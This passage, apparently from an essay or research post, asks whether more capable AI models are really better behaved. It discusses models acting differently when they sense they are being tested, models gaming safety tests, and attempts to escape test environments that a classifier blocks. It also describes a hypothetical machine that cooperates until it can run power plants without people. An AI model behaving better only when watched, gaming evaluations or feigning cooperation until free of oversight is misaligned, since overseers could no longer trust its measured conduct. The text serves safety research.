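*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites figures from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether a sense of being tested had shaped a real choice. The judge found this in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that the latest system card contains little or no information about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

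Some evidence comes from earlier models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, and adding that awareness reduced it. He also described an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more.

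This could make a model look as if it is improving when it isn't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models both misbehave 4% of the time when they recognize a test and 20% of the time when they don't. The older model recognizes 10% of tests and the newer one 60%. Their measured rates of misbehavior are

older: 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.4%

newer: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%

The newer model looks much better behaved, although its conduct is the same in both situations.

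Recognizing a test doesn't always improve behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the test measured and telling it something false had large effects in opposite directions.

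So a model's behavior may depend on what it thinks the test is for. A model has a reason to be honest if it thinks someone is testing its honesty, but it may see no reason to hold back if it thinks someone is testing its hacking skills in a simulation where nothing is real. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

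The finding by Hsu and Arnesen is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some tests make models look worse than they are. But a model in real use doesn't necessarily believe that nobody is watching, since it may expect its user to read everything it does.

### Why a good trend would not settle it

Even a steady improvement in all three quantities wouldn't show that intelligence was responsible, because developers change many things between models, including alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior on their three tests without trying to make it more intelligent. A change that large could easily account for a trend across several generations.

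It could even hide an effect in the other direction. The table gives made-up rates of misbehavior for four models.

| | Old alignment training | New alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 20% | 5% |
| More capable model | 30% | 8% |

With either the old or the new training, the more capable model behaves worse. But a company that released the less capable model with the old training, and then the more capable one with the new training, would report that bad behavior fell from 20% to 8%.

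Companies also improve the safeguards around their models. Anthropic now uses a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This should reduce incidents, but it doesn't make the model any kinder.

The evidence for this claim is limited partly by the tests used to measure behavior. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests someone built. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught models to game those tests.

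The most serious limitation of this evidence is that today's models have little power. The machine that worked with people at the power plants behaved perfectly until it could run the plants without them. Its record up to that point would have been identical to that of a machine that cared about people. Developers can switch off, retrain or replace today's models, so there are no data on how a model behaves once it no longer benefits from cooperating.

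The good behavior of present models may be entirely sincere. An agent that sends the police a useless tip, for example, isn't following a clever long-term plan to behave well only until it no longer has to. But present models behave well because of a situation that a superintelligence might not be in.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

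Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. But if they are right, the main reason for the low risk weakens as models become more capable. Someone who thinks capability itself makes models safer would expect the opposite.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

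### Isolating the effect of intelligence

To find out what intelligence contributes, researchers would have to vary capability while holding alignment training fixed. They could train models of several sizes on the same text, then give them all the same later training, with identical examples and rewards. They would repeat this several times for each size, because training involves chance, and measure all three quantities. They would also need versions with no alignment training, to see what capability does by itself.

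Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Tice and colleagues did the reverse, keeping model size fixed and varying the text about AI in the training data. OpenAI had five successive models continue the same set of roughly 100,000 conversations, so the situations were the same, but the models' training differed. Hägele and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models comes closest, because the models share a design and differ in size. However, it measured how consistent the models' errors were, not how kind the models were. Developers also often train small models on the output of larger ones, so even models from the same family may not have had the same training.

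A cheaper version would use a single model and vary how long it can think before acting, so its training would be the same in every condition. Hägele and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning improved performance on exam questions, and researchers could check whether it also improves conduct when a goal conflicts with a norm. This would test only one part of intelligence, however, since extra time doesn't give a model new knowledge.

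A positive result would still be ambiguous, because larger models might become kinder after the same training only because they learn more effectively. To test this, researchers could also train models of each size on examples of selfish behavior. If intelligence itself favors kindness, the larger models should be harder to make selfish, or should drift back toward kindness afterward. If they just learn more effectively, they should become selfish faster and more thoroughly than the small ones. The researchers would have to keep the models well contained, because emergent misalignment shows that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others.

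The experiment could establish a trend only over the range of capability that people can build and safely study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If such a change happened at a scale just above that of the largest model in the experiment, the results would not show it.
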